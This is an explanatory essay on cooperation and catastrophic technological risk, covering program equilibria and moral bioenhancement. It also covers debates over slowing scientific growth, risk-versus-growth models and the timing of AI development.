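In 1993 Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan let strangers talk before a single-round prisoner's dilemma and then asked them to predict each other's choices. About 74% of choices were cooperative. Predictions of cooperation were correct 81% of the time, and predictions of defection were correct 57% of the time.

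These predictions were better than chance, but they may not have been accurate enough for Gauthier's argument. By these figures, about 89% of cooperators were recognised, while 60% of defectors passed for cooperators. If each choice reflected a settled disposition, p would be about 0.79 and q about 0.60. Their ratio would be about 1.3, well below the minimum of 2 in the example above.

Capraro and Halpern (2016), in *Translucent Players*, consider players who may give themselves away when they decide to defect, for example by looking guilty. Suppose cooperating costs a player c and gives the other player b. An earlier version of the paper, *Translucent Players* (2014), shows that cooperation can be an equilibrium if

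αβb ≥ c,

where α is the chance that the other player notices the decision to defect and β is the chance that the other player would otherwise cooperate. If b is four times c and β is 50%, players need at least a 50% chance of being noticed. Here, cooperation depends on fear of discovery before the other player has chosen, so it does not require anyone to act against their expected interest.

### Programs that read each other's code

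Computer programs can have dispositions that others can read exactly. Suppose each player in a prisoner's dilemma submits a program that reads the other program's code before choosing. The simplest program that can sustain cooperation is one that cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) lists four works that describe this program, including those by J. V. Howard (1988) and Moshe Tennenholtz (2004).

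If both players submit this program, both get R. A player who submits anything else gets at most P, so neither gains by switching, even though the game lasts only one round. Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium. It is fragile because the programs have to match exactly. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that even an irrelevant comment added to one program would make the other defect.

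A sturdier program, called DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. Two such programs can cooperate with each other, though this seems circular, since each cooperates only if it can first prove that the other will. Their cooperation follows from a result in logic called Löb's theorem. If a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can prove the statement itself.

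If there were a proof that both programs cooperate, both would find it and cooperate, making the statement true. The programs can prove this, so by Löb's theorem they can prove that they will both cooperate. A version of the theorem for proofs of limited length shows that real programs can do this too, if they are allowed to search long enough. They are also safe from exploitation, because they cooperate only after proving that the other program will.

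Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, wrote computer-checkable proofs of many of these results. They also studied programs that get only partial information about each other. In their experiments, more transparency increased both how much cooperation was possible in equilibrium and how much emerged when successful programs multiplied. Joint defection remains an equilibrium even with full transparency, however, because if both programs always defect, neither gains by changing alone.

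Programs that cooperate too readily can also be hurt when others can read their code. Peter Danielson wrote one program that approximates Gauthier's constrained maximiser and another, the reciprocal cooperator, that cooperates only with programs whose cooperation depends on its own. Both cooperate with copies of themselves and defect against programs that always defect. But the reciprocal cooperator defects against programs that always cooperate and earns T, while the constrained maximiser cooperates with them and earns R.

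The objection that a player may reconsider when the time comes to act does not apply to programs, because the code that others have read also makes the choice. But Binmore would point out that choosing a program is a different game from choosing a move.

### Can others read the disposition of a state or a firm?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that firms and countries may be more transparent than people, because they may have to deliberate in public before they act. Duclaux and colleagues count company bylaws and government constitutions among the commitments that others can read. A government that needs a parliamentary vote to leave a treaty will have trouble leaving it in secret.

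But officials interpret a constitution, amend it and sometimes ignore it, so outsiders cannot be sure that officials follow the published rules. States have badly misread each other over biological weapons, for example. Soviet officials did not believe that the United States had given up its programme, and other countries failed for years to see the scale of the Soviet one. In Gauthier's terms, the first mistake lowers p and the second raises q.

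Mistakes of the second kind are especially costly when a technology could be decisive. With the payoffs of 50, 1, −1 and −50 discussed earlier for a game in which one defection can wipe out years of gains, the condition becomes

p/q > 1 + 24.5/r.

If half of all states are constrained maximisers, p must be more than 50 times q. A state would have to judge its rivals correctly about 98% of the time, compared with about 79% for the payoffs in the earlier example.

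Changes of leadership add to the difficulty. A state may correctly judge that its rival's government is trustworthy and then face a different government a few years later. If each of two cooperative governments has a 10% chance each year of being replaced by one that would defect, the chance that both remain cooperative after five years is 35%. Firms face a similar problem when they change chief executives or need money from new investors.

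Secrecy is another obstacle. A state can safely publish its decision rule, such as a promise to hold back as long as others do. But its rival also has to know that the state is following the rule, which raises the same conflict between transparency and security that makes arms inspections so hard to agree on. A firm can more easily admit independent evaluators, as Anthropic has begun to do, but they may learn more about what the firm is doing now than about what its next leaders would do.

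Rivals therefore have good reason to rely less on each other's character than on arrangements that any leader would be worse off for breaking. A law that fines a firm for exceeding a limit still applies after the firm's founder leaves. Such a law is one of Parfit's political solutions, and it can work even on a firm with no disposition to cooperate.

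## Should moral dispositions be improved before intelligence?

Laws and inspections are easier to apply to firms and states than to one person who makes a weapon in secret. Partly for this reason, the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue that people need stronger moral motives, and that researchers should look for drugs or genetic treatments to provide them. They call this moral bioenhancement. They first argued for it in a 2008 paper on the dangers of cognitive enhancement (improving abilities such as memory and reasoning), and developed the argument in *Unfit for the Future* (Savulescu and Persson, 2012).

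### The argument

1. It is easier to cause great harm than to do an equal amount of good.
2. As knowledge grows, more people gain the power to cause very great harm.
3. In a large population, at least a few people will want to use that power.
4. Human altruism and trust evolved in small groups, so most people care too little about strangers and future generations to deal with global dangers.
5. Cognitive enhancement would speed up the growth of knowledge without making people care more about others.
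6. Cognitive enhancement without moral enhancement therefore adds to the danger.

To defend the first premise, Persson and Savulescu (2011) point out in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* that most drivers could kill several people on any day by driving into a crowd, but may never have a chance to save as many. They compare a life to a house of cards, which falls if someone removes a single card. The extreme case is "ultimate harm", which makes worthwhile life on Earth impossible for ever. Nobody can do an equal amount of good, because nobody can guarantee that life will continue for ever.

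Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, rejects the premise that it is easier to harm people than to help them. He points to Jasper Schuringa, an airline passenger who in 2009 helped to stop a man from blowing up a plane carrying 290 people, and to vaccines, which have saved many millions. Persson and Savulescu reply that people can save lives on this scale only when those lives are already under threat, and that eradicating smallpox took a ten-year worldwide campaign. But their argument needs only the weaker claim that defences sometimes fail to keep up with new weapons, as when a disease spreads faster than anyone can make a vaccine.

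The third premise is about a malicious few, while the fourth is about nearly everyone. Persson and Savulescu (2017), in *The Duty to be Morally Enhanced*, note that a hundred people's suffering does not move us a hundred times as much as one person's. People also feel little responsibility for harm they cause together, such as wearing out a lawn by walking across it. Stronger altruism might help with climate change even if some people never acquired it, but it would not stop a terrorist who lacked it.

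### What do they conclude about intelligence?

In their 2008 paper, Persson and Savulescu conclude that scientific progress is "in one respect for the worse" because it makes the misuse of weapons of mass destruction more likely, and that cognitive enhancement would add to this problem until effective moral enhancement is in use. This does not mean progress is bad overall. Harris also quotes passages in which they go further, writing that moral enhancement would have to reach everyone to eliminate the risk, and that it should be compulsory if it is safe and effective.

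Critics took this as a call to postpone cognitive enhancement. Persson and Savulescu deny that they want a delay, because faster scientific progress may be necessary to find means of moral enhancement in time. They ask, "Why can't we have both?" However, they do speculate that technological development has been bad on balance since the mid-twentieth century, when it first made ultimate harm possible, and will remain so until people can handle it responsibly.

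By 2017, Persson and Savulescu were calling their proposal "cautious". They accept that people could misuse moral bioenhancement, that it would have to be combined with education and better laws, and that researchers may never find a safe and effective method. They want researchers to explore the possibility, and they still do not rule out treating people without their consent, especially children. They therefore consider moral improvement urgent, but do not hold that all cognitive improvement must wait for it.

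### What would it cost to wait?

Harris argues that if cognitive enhancement were postponed, people would die every day from causes that faster science might have prevented. Better science might also protect humanity from asteroids and new diseases, which moral improvement alone cannot stop. Fenton, in *The perils of failing to enhance*, adds that moral bioenhancement itself depends on scientific progress. Postponing cognitive enhancement could therefore prolong the danger the delay was meant to reduce.

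Whether using cognitive enhancement to speed up moral enhancement is safer depends on how much time it saves and how much danger it adds. Suppose moral enhancement is 40 years away, and the chance of a catastrophe is 0.2% a year until then, or about 8% in total. If cognitive enhancement halves the wait but raises the annual risk to 0.3%, the total falls to about 6%. If the annual risk rises to 0.5%, the total is about 10%. Nobody knows the time saved or the added risk well enough to settle the question this way.

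Persson and Savulescu compared further scientific progress to a lottery with a 1% chance of losing everything and a 2% chance of a small gain. Fenton objected that the gain would be large for people who suffer from disease or failed harvests, and that humanity may need better science to survive climate change. Persson and Savulescu replied that even a slight risk of a major catastrophe deserves special weight. But that principle applies equally to catastrophes that science might prevent, so it does not by itself favour caution about cognitive enhancement.

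Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, propose giving cognitive enhancement first to researchers working on moral enhancement. Once these researchers had found a safe and effective moral treatment, anyone else who wanted cognitive enhancement would have to accept the moral treatment too, which would give selfish people a reason to take it. However, the researchers themselves would become more intelligent without any moral improvement, and the plan would fail if a rival country offered cognitive enhancement without the condition.

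### Would moral enhancement take away freedom?

Harris thinks good behaviour has no moral worth unless people are free to behave badly. He quotes Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God makes humans "Sufficient to have stood, though free to fall".

Persson and Savulescu reply that moral enhancement need not reduce freedom. If people can be free even if their choices are fully determined, an enhanced person is as free as someone who is naturally good. If freedom requires choices that are not fully determined, no treatment can fully determine them, and people remain free to act badly.

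This is a good answer to the worry that treated people would become robots, but it does not justify forcing anyone to take the treatment. To justify compulsion, Persson and Savulescu compare it to laws and upbringing, which also coerce people. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (Persson and Savulescu, 2016), they also defend an imaginary "God Machine", a computer that would predict people's decisions and block only atrocious acts. They argue that it would leave people with extensive freedom and that protecting victims would justify the restriction.

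In *Moral Blindness*, Harris (2016) distinguishes being more moral from being more motivated to be moral. The difference matters in a technology race because, as Tan's model implies, two AI developers that each think their own work is safer than the other's might race harder if they cared more about humanity. Persson and Savulescu accept that stronger motives need good moral reasoning to guide them, which makes it harder to improve morals without also improving thinking.

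### Can moral and cognitive improvement be separated?

Carter and Gordon, in *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, argue that cognitive and moral enhancement cannot be wholly separate aims. They imagine a man who memorises sports statistics until he neglects his relationships and cannot make sensible everyday decisions. He knows more than most people, but his thinking is defective because he lacks wisdom. Carter and Gordon regard wisdom as both a cognitive and a moral good, so on their view real cognitive enhancement would include some moral improvement and be less dangerous than Persson and Savulescu fear.

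This may be right about what it means to think well, but a treatment could improve some abilities without bringing wisdom. A drug that only improved concentration would still help a terrorist build a weapon, whether or not it counted as real cognitive enhancement.

Harris's more practical reason to expect some overlap is that prejudice often rests on false beliefs, which education can correct. Persson and Savulescu agree that this helps, but point out that people often fail to do what they know is right. The Warwick experiments also suggest the overlap is limited, since people with higher intelligence scores were better at sustaining cooperation but not noticeably kinder. Better reasoning might therefore help rivals who would both gain from restraint, but there is less reason to think it would change someone who wants to cause harm.

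### Who would accept the treatment?

Glannon (2018) points out in *Moral Enhancement as a Collective Action Problem* that a moral enhancement programme would itself need widespread cooperation. Healthy volunteers would have to risk their health in trials, and the programme would then fail unless a majority of people accepted the treatment.

People might also refuse moral bioenhancement because they could take advantage of those who accept it. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, a review of the debate, describes this worry and a similar one about countries, which might each wait for others to go first. It also gives Mark Walker's reply that virtuous people need not be meek.

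Whether people do better by refusing the treatment depends on what it does. The table uses the payoffs from the earlier example of two states choosing whether to build a weapon. An unconditional altruist always cooperates. A conditional cooperator, much like Gauthier's constrained maximiser, cooperates only with people who will cooperate in return, and in this example can always recognise them. An untreated person always defects. Each number is the payoff to the person in that row.

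| | Meets an unconditional altruist | Meets a conditional cooperator | Meets an untreated person |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unconditional altruist** | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| **Conditional cooperator** | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| **Untreated person** | 8 | 3 | 3 |

If the treatment produces unconditional altruists, deciding whether to take it is a prisoner's dilemma. A person who refuses gets 8 instead of 6 when others accept, and 3 instead of 0 when others refuse. If it produces conditional cooperators, a person who refuses gets 3 instead of 6 when others accept, and does no better than by accepting when others refuse. In a population with both kinds of treated people, refusing gives a higher payoff only if more than 60% of them are unconditional altruists.

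Conditional cooperation therefore removes the reward for refusing, if people can judge each other well. Persson and Savulescu recognise the danger of exploitation. They suggest that altruism evolved to be narrow because people who were generous to every stranger would have attracted free-riders. They want to strengthen the sense of justice as well as altruism, and they say the idea that people should get what they deserve comes from tit for tat. A stronger sense of justice might then make people conditional cooperators. But they also suggest that justice may require more equality and less attention to what people deserve, which could weaken this protection against exploitation.

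### Would a few remaining defectors defeat the plan?

Conditional cooperators can refuse to deal with a cheat, but that will not stop someone who wants to release a deadly virus. Harris objects that, by Persson and Savulescu's own reasoning, one malevolent person whom the treatment missed could still cause a catastrophe.

The calculation is the same as for the unilateralist's curse. Suppose a million people could each cause a catastrophe, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in a given year. The chance that at least one does is 63% a year. If moral enhancement makes 99% of them harmless, the chance falls to 1% a year, which still adds up to 63% over a century.

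Harris is right that the plan would not eliminate the risk, but it could delay a catastrophe by decades. Reducing the number of people with access to the means to cause one from a million to 10,000 would help just as much. With both measures, the risk over a century would fall to about 1%.

These figures assume that untreated people are no more dangerous than the rest. If 1% of people account for 90% of the danger and they refuse treatment, treating everyone else removes only 10% of it. Compulsion might not solve this, because the most dangerous people would have the strongest reasons to evade treatment, and some might be running the programme. A related difficulty, which Persson and Savulescu call the "bootstrapping" problem, is that morally imperfect people would have to carry out the moral enhancement.

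*The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement* compares the treatment to vaccination and argues that it could reduce immoral behaviour without reaching everyone. This is plausible for behaviour such as corruption, which people are more likely to engage in when others do. The argument is less reassuring for attacks that one person can carry out.

Moral enhancement would also do little to prevent accidents. Harris cites the astronomer Martin Rees's warning about "global village idiots", who could cause a disaster through incompetence. If accidents made up half the danger, removing all malice would still leave that half. Persson and Savulescu accept this and say that moral enhancement is necessary but not sufficient.

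### Does any treatment work?

Persson and Savulescu argue that altruism and a sense of justice have a biological basis, partly because identical twins tend to resemble each other in these traits. This suggests that a treatment could in principle strengthen them, but it doesn't show how to develop one.

The hormone oxytocin, which people can take as a nasal spray, can increase trust and generosity, but perhaps only towards one's own group. Persson and Savulescu describe experiments in which people who had taken it were more willing to sacrifice one person to save several others if that person was of a different race. A drug that strengthened loyalty this way could make cooperation harder in a conflict between countries.

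Results for propranolol, a heart drug, show how hard it can be to decide what counts as moral improvement. Carter and Gordon cite one study in which it reduced unconscious racial bias and another in which it made people less likely to give utilitarian answers to moral questions. Most people would welcome the first effect, but whether the second is an improvement depends on whether utilitarianism is right.

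*Towards a systematic evaluation of moral bioenhancement* found almost no consensus on the subject after more than a decade of debate. Psychedelic drugs are a newer candidate, but *Psychedelics as moral bioenhancers* is a plan for reviewing the ethical arguments about them and does not test whether they work. None of these findings shows that a drug can make people more willing to sacrifice for strangers in other countries. For now, the available means of moral improvement are mainly upbringing, education and laws, which Harris, Persson and Savulescu all support.

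## Should the growth of knowledge be slowed?

Since there is no proven way to make people less dangerous, another option is to slow the growth of the knowledge that gives them dangerous powers. Although holding back is the cooperative move in a race, holding back knowledge is usually uncooperative.

Economists call knowledge a public good. Any number of people can use a proof or a vaccine recipe without using it up, and once it is public, its discoverer cannot easily stop them. Sharing a discovery therefore helps others, though the person who shares it often loses something by doing so.

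Suppose two laboratories each have a useful result. Publishing it lowers a laboratory's payoff by 2, because its rival catches up, but raises the rival's payoff by 5. Now suppose each result would help someone make a weapon. Publishing it earns a laboratory credit worth 2 but exposes the other laboratory to an expected harm of 5.

| | Useful result | Dangerous result |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative move | Publish | Withhold |
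| T, defect alone | 5 | 2 |
| R, both cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| P, both defect | 0 | −3 |
| S, cooperate alone | −2 | −5 |

Both cases are prisoner's dilemmas, but a laboratory defects in the first by keeping its result secret and in the second by publishing it. Scientific institutions were built mainly to discourage secrecy. Journals and prizes reward whoever publishes first, and a patent gives an inventor a temporary monopoly in return for explaining the invention. The same rewards also encourage people to publish dangerous results.

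Holding back is cooperative only if the risk falls on others. Even then, rivals who agree to hold back may be cooperating at someone else's expense, as two drug companies would be if they agreed to delay a cure.

### The case for restraint

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued for "relinquishment" in a 2000 magazine article, *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*. He wanted people to stop developing the most dangerous technologies and limit their pursuit of the knowledge behind them. Building a nuclear weapon takes rare materials and large facilities, but Joy feared that misusing genetic engineering, nanotechnology or robotics would take little more than knowledge. He also feared that the products of these technologies might copy themselves, so that a small group could do enormous harm. One of his precedents was the American decision to give up biological weapons,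 though the Soviet Union did not give up its own.

Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis (2019) gives a more general reason for worry. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no known way to put one back. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but the urn may also contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

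Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from common materials. Physicists did not know in advance that making one would be difficult. If it had been easy, some of the millions of people able to make a bomb would have used one. Bostrom hypothesizes that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely, unless the world becomes much better at preventing crimes and governing itself globally.

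### The case for growth

Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that nobody can predict the course of history, because it depends on the growth of knowledge, which nobody can predict. A government that stops a line of research therefore cannot know which cures or defences it is giving up.

The physicist David Deutsch adds that safety comes from knowledge. An essay from Human Progress gives his example of Oxfordshire, where a winter night could kill anyone without clothes or shelter. People survive there because earlier generations learned to make houses, farms and hospitals. Without new knowledge, humanity would also have no defence against an asteroid or a new disease. Deutsch rejects Bostrom's picture of the urn because he thinks each white ball reduces the number of black ones.

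If each discovery has a 0.1% chance of destroying civilisation, the chance of surviving a thousand of them is 37%. But if each discovery also makes the next one 1% less dangerous, the chance of surviving any number of them is at least 90%. Deutsch gives a reason to expect discoveries to reduce later risks, but not to expect them to reduce those risks enough. Supporters of the growth of knowledge also can't predict it any better than its critics can, so Popper's argument cannot show that the next discovery will be safe.

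### What would enforcement require?

Restraint matters most, and is hardest to enforce, when many people could each cause a catastrophe. If a million people could do so, even stopping 99% of them might not be enough. Moral enhancement has the same problem. To show what near-perfect prevention might involve, Bostrom imagined everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones, with software and, when necessary, officials monitoring the feeds.

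Such a system could stop a killer, but it could also keep a government in power forever. If it lowered the chance of a catastrophe this century from 20% to 10% but created a 15% chance of permanent tyranny, it would be worth having only if the tyranny would be less than two-thirds as bad as the catastrophe.

Milder controls can also entrench power. In the working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) warns that an AI pause with an exemption for national security could move development into the armed forces, with less public oversight and a greater risk of coups. A temporary pause could become permanent, or chips and algorithms could keep improving during the pause, so that AI leaps ahead when it ends.

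But without controls, competition may decide the future instead of people. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi gives the example of farming. Early farmers were less well nourished than hunter-gatherers and had more disease, but farming fed more people per acre, so farmers tended to win fights over land. Farming spread across the world without anyone deciding that it should. Assadi thinks a world government or strong agreements between states could stop competition from deciding the future, but that the attempt could bring serious risks. A third possibility is technology that makes defence much easier than attack, which would let communities ignore competitive pressure without anyone governing them all.

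### Does going faster reduce the danger?

Even if restraint could be enforced safely, it might not reduce the risk, depending on whether the danger comes from living with a technology or from developing it. Bostrom called these "state risk" and "step risk". Toby Ord, another philosopher, calls step risk "transition risk", as Binder notes in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*.

Suppose a dangerous period will end once technology has advanced far enough, which will take 100 years at the current pace or 50 at twice that pace. The table shows the chance of surviving the period.

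| | 100 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| State risk: 0.2% a year | 82% | 90% |
| Transition risk: ten steps, 2% each | 82% | 82% |

Going faster reduces the state risk, because people spend less time in danger, but not the transition risk, because they still take the same ten steps. Stopping before the first step would avoid the transition risk, but people would then live with the state risk indefinitely. At 0.2% a year, the chance of survival falls to 37% after 500 years and 14% after 1,000.

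Earlier economic models often assumed that a world without further progress would be perfectly safe. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that if dangerous technologies already exist, the growth rate that minimises the risk of catastrophe is typically positive and may be high. Below that rate, faster growth makes people both richer and safer. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has also argued for a healthy American lead in AI.

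A positive rate may still be slower than the current one. Suppose that doubling the pace of development quadruples the yearly transition risk, because people have less time to learn from each experiment. It also halves the time spent in danger, so the total transition risk doubles while the total state risk halves. If v is the pace relative to today's, the chance of survival is

e^−(a/v + bv),

where a is the total state risk at the current pace and b the total transition risk. The safest pace is the square root of a/b. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.05, people should go twice as fast, which raises their chance of survival from 78% to 82%. If b is 0.8, they should go half as fast, which raises it from 37% to 45%.

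According to the paper, faster growth increases transition risk if danger rises more than in proportion to the pace of experiments. In that case, slowing growth can be the right choice, as long as it stops short of a permanent halt. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business blog's commentary on the paper, quotes this passage but draws a much stronger lesson, that caution belongs "in steering and reinforcement, not in braking".

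The argument against a halt also assumes that state risk stays the same if technology stops advancing. But governments can lower that risk without new technology, by destroying weapons or improving their relations.

### Will richer societies choose to be safer?

Faster growth leads to safety only if the danger eventually falls. In a fuller account of the model, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) give an economic reason to expect that it will. A planner can lower the yearly hazard by giving up some consumption, for example by banning a risky production method or paying to detect new diseases. A poor society gives up no consumption for safety, so the hazard rises as technology advances. As people get richer, an extra purchase matters less to them and they place more value on protecting their lives, so they begin to spend heavily on safety.

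The hazard therefore rises and then falls, a pattern the paper calls an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar curve for pollution. In the model, the hazard falls fast enough to make lasting survival possible only if γ is above 1. Economists use γ to measure how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as a person consumes more. Doubling a person's consumption halves the value of the next dollar if γ is 1, and cuts it to a quarter if γ is 2.

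In the main simulation, γ is 1.5, technology grows by 2% a year and the hazard today is about 0.1% a year. The hazard peaks in about 25 years, and the chance of long-term survival is about 65%. Jumping ahead ten years would raise that chance by only 0.7 percentage points. But permanently doubling the growth rate would at least halve the total remaining risk, which would raise the chance of survival to about 81% or more.

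These gains depend on safety improving along with technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety improves with time, regardless of technology. The hazard is A/(1 + t)², where A is the level of technology, starting at 1, and t is time. If A never grows, the chance of survival is 37%. If A grows as the square root of 1 + t, the chance is 14%. If A grows as (1 + t)^1.5, catastrophe is certain. Fudenberg and Koh similarly assume that the safety threshold for AI rises at a fixed rate, which is why slowing down can help in their model.

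The policy result also assumes a single planner who makes good decisions. Rival states may spend their growing wealth on weapons, because each sees the other as the main threat to its safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad enough policy could reverse their conclusion, and cite Shulman and Thornley, who argue that current policy is far from optimal. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also say they are not arguing against regulating risky technologies, since strict regulation is one of the main ways growth makes people safer in their model.

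### How much risk is growth worth?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner ask how to minimise the risk of catastrophe. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford (not the Jones who compared cooperation at different universities), asks how much of that risk people should accept in return for growth. In his simplest example, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. People can turn it off at any time, which ends both the risk and the growth.

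They should stop when another year of growth is worth no more than the added risk. If u(c) is the value of living for a year with consumption c, and u′(c) is the value of a little more consumption, that happens when

0.10 × c × u′(c) = 0.01 × u(c).

The answer depends heavily on γ. The table assumes that a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption at the start.

| γ | Years before stopping | Consumption by then | Chance of extinction |
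|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times as high | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times as high | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times as high | 2% |

When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same value, so people keep gambling long after they have become rich. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much value as the one before, so there is a limit to how much even unlimited consumption is worth. With the numbers above, people should then accept a one-off extinction risk of at most 14% in return for unlimited consumption.

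γ therefore supports caution in one model and growth in the other. If it is high, people have less reason to risk their lives for more wealth, but wealth also makes them more willing to pay for safety. Jones's simple model leaves out the second effect, because turning off the AI already makes people completely safe.

The newsletter post *AI acceleration* notes that Jones finds one important exception to the case for caution. People might accept much more risk if AI would help them live longer, because both the gain and the possible loss are years of life. Someone who cares only about the expected length of their life should accept up to a 50% chance of immediate death for a treatment that would otherwise double the time they have left.

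### When should superintelligence arrive?

Bostrom's working paper applies this reasoning to superintelligence. He compares developing it to risky surgery for a fatal condition rather than to Russian roulette, since everyone alive will otherwise die. Suppose people have 40 years left on average, and a successful superintelligence would extend this to 1,400 by ending ageing. Launching it then raises life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If it would add only 20 years, the limit is about 33%.

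People could also wait for safer systems. Suppose the risk at launch is 10% today and research lowers it by a fifth each year. The best time to launch depends on how much people lose by waiting.

| Aim | Cost of waiting | Best delay |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's survival | 0.2% yearly risk of another catastrophe | About 11 years |
| Life expectancy of people now alive | 2.5% yearly risk of death | About 5 weeks |

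Bostrom's formula gives the second figure. It also gives the first if the only harm from waiting is the risk of another catastrophe. The figures differ almost entirely because the second also counts ordinary deaths during the delay. For people now alive, the best delay rises to about seven years if the initial risk is 50%.

Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest just after the first capable systems exist, when researchers can study them directly. He therefore tends to favour building such systems quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. In a race, though, moving quickly at first may make the pause impossible, because a developer can stop to test its system only if its rivals are far behind or stop too.

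Bostrom deliberately sets aside future generations, whose possible loss is the main reason many people give extinction so much weight. His calculation also leaves out how people feel about such a gamble. By that calculation, a treatment certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 years would be worthwhile, since the average would be 42 years instead of 40. Bostrom does consider some forms of risk aversion, which lengthen the best delay without changing the general pattern, and says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, still reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

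### Changing the order of discoveries

If some knowledge increases danger and some reduces it, the order of discoveries may matter more than their overall speed. Differential progress means advancing protective knowledge first, for example by developing vaccines before methods of making viruses deadlier. It does not require halting science, which John von Neumann called "contrary to the whole ethos of the industrial age" in 1955. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which quotes him, suggests that even a few years of differential progress could be valuable if AI is about to transform the world.

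In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) works out what this could mean for an AI company. Slowing down does not reduce the risk of each step to a stronger model, and it lengthens the time people live with dangerous ones. Safety knowledge reduces both risks, so the benefit of a delay depends on how much researchers learn during it.

In Gan's model, a company first puts all its computing power into safety research and then develops its models along the path it would have followed anyway. Because computing power quadruples every year, a company that starts development a year late can follow the same path with one-eighth of its computers instead of half. It can use the rest to serve customers or continue safety research.

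In one scenario, this lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, while customers lose 13% of the value of the company's services over five years. These figures are based on forecasters' judgements, and nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the risk. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy could keep the monthly risk under the proposed limit without delaying development by more than a year.

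### Can rivals all gain from more time to think?

Tomasik, whose main concern is reducing suffering, applies the idea to wisdom as well as technology. He argues in *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* that a slower and more reflective world can be better for people with opposing values. An AI race pressures each team to build something that can win, even if the result falls far short of what the team wants.

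Two teams racing to build an AI can both gain from going slower, even if neither adopts the other's values. Suppose they are equally matched and have completely different aims. If both hurry, the winner's AI would achieve 40% of the winner's aims and none of the loser's, so each team can expect 20%. If both take their time, it would achieve 90% of the winner's aims, and each can expect 45%. They could also use the time to agree on a compromise that achieves 60% of each team's aims.

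Economic growth may also make people wiser, by encouraging trade, democracy and education. Tomasik replies that what matters is how wise people are when a dangerous technology arrives. Suppose AI is ten technological steps away, and society gains one point of wisdom with each step and another with each decade. If the steps take 50 years, it gains 15 points, and if they take 100, it gains 20. Faster growth therefore adds more wisdom per year but leaves society with less when AI arrives. Tomasik imagines people in the Middle Ages rapidly developing technology to the verge of AI, without the centuries in which institutions and moral ideas improved.

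However, Tomasik acknowledges that conditions might get worse during a delay, for example through a new cold war. Stagnation could also make politics more of a fight over fixed resources, and if slow growth led to war, governments might rush to build AI for military use. He is therefore unsure whether faster economic growth is good or bad overall.

Tomasik was more definite about who should slow down. If the people pursuing fast breakthroughs carry on while everyone else stops to reflect, careful people are less likely to shape the result. Suppose ten teams are equally likely to build a powerful AI first, and five of them are careful. If four of the careful teams drop out, the chance that a careful team wins falls from 50% to 17%. Slowing one country could have a similar effect, though he thought the world's overall pace mattered more than whether the United States or China led.

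### Telling safe knowledge from dangerous knowledge

Differential progress requires someone to judge in advance which discoveries will make people safer. In 1940 the mathematician G. H. Hardy wrote that nobody had found a warlike use for number theory or relativity, or seemed likely to for many years. Armies now encrypt messages with number theory and correct for relativity when they guide weapons by satellite. Safety research can have surprising effects too. Researchers developed methods of training AI on human feedback partly to make it follow people's intentions, but the same methods helped turn language models into popular products, which intensified the race.

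Even good reviewers would stop more safe projects than dangerous ones if dangerous projects were rare. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 projects are dangerous and reviewers judge each project correctly 90% of the time. They would stop 9 dangerous projects and 99 safe ones, and let one dangerous project through. More dangerous projects might get through if researchers knew how to make them look safe.

Stopping a technology can also push people towards something worse. The forum post *Safe Stasis Fallacy* points out that opposition to nuclear power led people to burn more coal, because they did not use less electricity. Someone who wants to slow one technology therefore has to ask what people will use instead.

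These difficulties are smaller when restrictions apply close to the point of use. Reviewers can judge the danger of a finished virus design more reliably than that of a proposal to study how viruses enter cells, and restricting the design gives up less useful knowledge. Governments can also regulate what people do with a technology while leaving most of the science free. But regulating use comes too late if publishing the design is itself dangerous. Wrongly withholding a paper is easier to correct than wrongly publishing it, because a journal can publish the paper later but cannot take it back once the wrong people have read it.
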